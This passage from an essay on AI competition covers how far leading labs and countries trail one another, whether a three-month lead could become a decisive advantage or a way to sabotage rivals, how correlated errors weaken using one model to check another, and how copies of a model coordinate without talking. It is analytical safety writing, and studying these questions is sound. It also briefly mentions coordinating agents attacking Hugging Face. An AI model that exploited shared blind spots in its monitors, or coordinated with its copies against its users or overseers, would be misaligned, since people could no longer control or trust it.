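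Many of these changes were also between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini in December 2024, and its GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro in August 2025. OpenAI had the highest score in Epoch AI's table from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. That is much longer than a median of seven weeks suggests. But the lead was never comfortable, since Anthropic was only 0.3 points behind by the end of that period and had drawn level by October.

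Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are fairly close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is no sign on this measure that open models are catching up. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues were more impressed by the newest open models, which they thought could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic commercially successful.

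The race is less close between countries than between companies. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and always by at least four. If the American government took control of the country's AI companies, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival would grow from weeks to months without any technical advance.

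All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. A developer could be further ahead than its rivals know, or could hold back a model while a competitor secretly catches up.

### What three months would be worth

The difference in ability between a leader and a follower depends on the pace of progress as well as on the time between them:

margin in points = lead in years × points gained per year

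At 15 points a year, a three-month lead is 3.75 points. If progress were ten times faster, it would be 37.5 points. In Epoch AI's table, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o is 32 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. At that faster pace, a company three months behind could therefore be at a greater disadvantage than someone using GPT-4o in mid-2026.

The close race of the mid-2020s is therefore weak evidence about a later, faster period. Yudkowsky could accept that the race is close now, because he expected the decisive gap to open near the end. Christiano would expect close competition both now and later.

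Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could gain control of the world without any sudden jump. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast, so a 30-year lead in the original would correspond to a lead of between four months and three years. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and offered an improved version.

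One objection to this argument is that rivals speed up too. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its progress accelerates from 15 to 150 points a year. The table shows its margin a year later.

| What the rival does | Lead in time | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 15 points a year | 11 months | 139 |
| Makes the same acceleration three months after the leader | 3 months | 37 |
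| Also learns to copy the leader ten times as fast | 9 days | 4 |

If the acceleration comes from using AI to do research, a rival with a similar model and enough chips should be able to speed up too. Grace made the related point that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate.

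However, the margin stays at 4 points only if copying speeds up as much as research does. Some kinds of copying could, because a rival's AI might reconstruct a method from a few hints, or the rival might train its own model on answers from the leader's model. Other kinds depend on people changing jobs or on new chips arriving, which would still take months. The leader can stop others from training on its answers by keeping its best model private, but it loses the sales that pay for more chips.

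Even a margin of 37 points would give the leader control of the world only if it could use that margin in time. Three months is too short to build many factories or weapons, but it might be long enough to break into rivals' computers and sabotage their research. Security at the second-placed company could therefore matter as much as the speed of its research.

### Shared faults

Barnett worried that systems built on a few base models would inherit the same faults, though he thought such a concentrated industry would be easier to control. Researchers call heavy reliance on one system, or on several very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that systems built from the same pretrained parts tend to reject the same people.

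Models without a common parent can also resemble each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that different models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared only models from different developers and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

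This would weaken any plan to have one company's model check another's. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of faults would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 6 per cent if the second missed 60 per cent of the faults the first missed. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

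Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got none (0.75²⁰). Shared faults don't explain all of the difference, because 20 careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm makes it more likely that someone is rejected everywhere, and conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

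Forecasting gives an even higher figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. For *n* equally variable forecasts with correlation *r*, averaging leaves this share of the original variance:

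(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

Averaging forecasts from three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 leaves 85 per cent of a single forecast's error variance, whereas averaging three independent forecasts would leave 33 per cent. The three models therefore reduce the variance about as much as 1.2 independent ones would.

But Spiro's measure can make forecasters look more alike than they are. He subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two people who gave every event a probability close to 50 per cent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared information. He compared the models' result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from other research. All three models were also old by 2026.

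*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) identifies a similar problem with the multiple-choice results. Suppose that two unrelated models each get 95 per cent of easy questions right and 45 per cent of hard ones. If half the questions are easy, each model's accuracy is 70 per cent. Someone who knew only that accuracy would expect the models to be both right or both wrong on 58 per cent of questions. The actual figure would be about 70 per cent, because some questions are harder than others. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between real models disappeared, and in some cases it reversed.

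This correction can hide faults that all the models share. Researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so questions affected by a shared fault will simply look difficult. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models looked almost unrelated. The measured similarity increased as the researchers added other companies' models. They could not tell whether leading models are independent or so similar that the test fails.

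The evidence from writing tasks is also mixed. A 2025 paper claimed that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because their metaphors for time fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from three companies and found many more than two groups, although 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. It concluded that the published evidence didn't establish a hivemind. It also found that different instructions reliably made the answers more varied, so some of the similarity comes from how people use the models.

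Models can make the same errors, such as misjudging the same job applicants, without sharing goals or working together, just as two doctors can make the same mistake because they learned from the same outdated textbook. Similar training could still give models from different companies the same unwanted aims, but these studies didn't test for that.

### Whether copies are one agent or many

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they should be better at cooperating than models from different companies. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with open-ended tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching a partner's answer or for giving a different one. The partners couldn't communicate.

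| Aim | Copies of the same model that gave the same answer | People who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match the partner | 72% | 31% |
| Avoid matching | 27% | 3.5% |

Copies of the same model were much better than people at choosing the same answer, but much worse at choosing different ones. Avoiding a match should be easy, since two players who choose letters at random will pick different ones 25 times out of 26. Many of the models wrote that they needed an obscure answer, but copies tended to settle on the same one. They avoided matches more often when the researchers told them to write a long list and choose from it at random. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

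Copies could coordinate to some extent even if their operators cut off all communication between them, provided the plan required every copy to do the same thing. Dividing up a job would be harder because many copies might choose the same part. Copies that can communicate can assign the parts, as OpenAI's agents showed when they exchanged messages before attacking Hugging Face.

Ballestero and colleagues, though, supplied the goal in their experiment. Copies that coordinate well might still choose different goals for themselves, even if their parameters are identical. If every copy wants to finish its own task, they all have the same motive, but two copies that need the same chip are rivals. To be a single agent in the sense the early picture needs, copies must care about the same outcome, whichever copy brings it about.

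Researchers could test for this by giving two copies opposing jobs, such as negotiating for a buyer and a seller. If each copy bargains for its own customer, the copies have two sets of goals even though they are the same model. If both repeatedly sacrifice their customers' interests for the same unassigned purpose, they are acting as one agent. The same test would work on models from different companies, where a shared purpose would be more worrying because customers expect those models to be independent.
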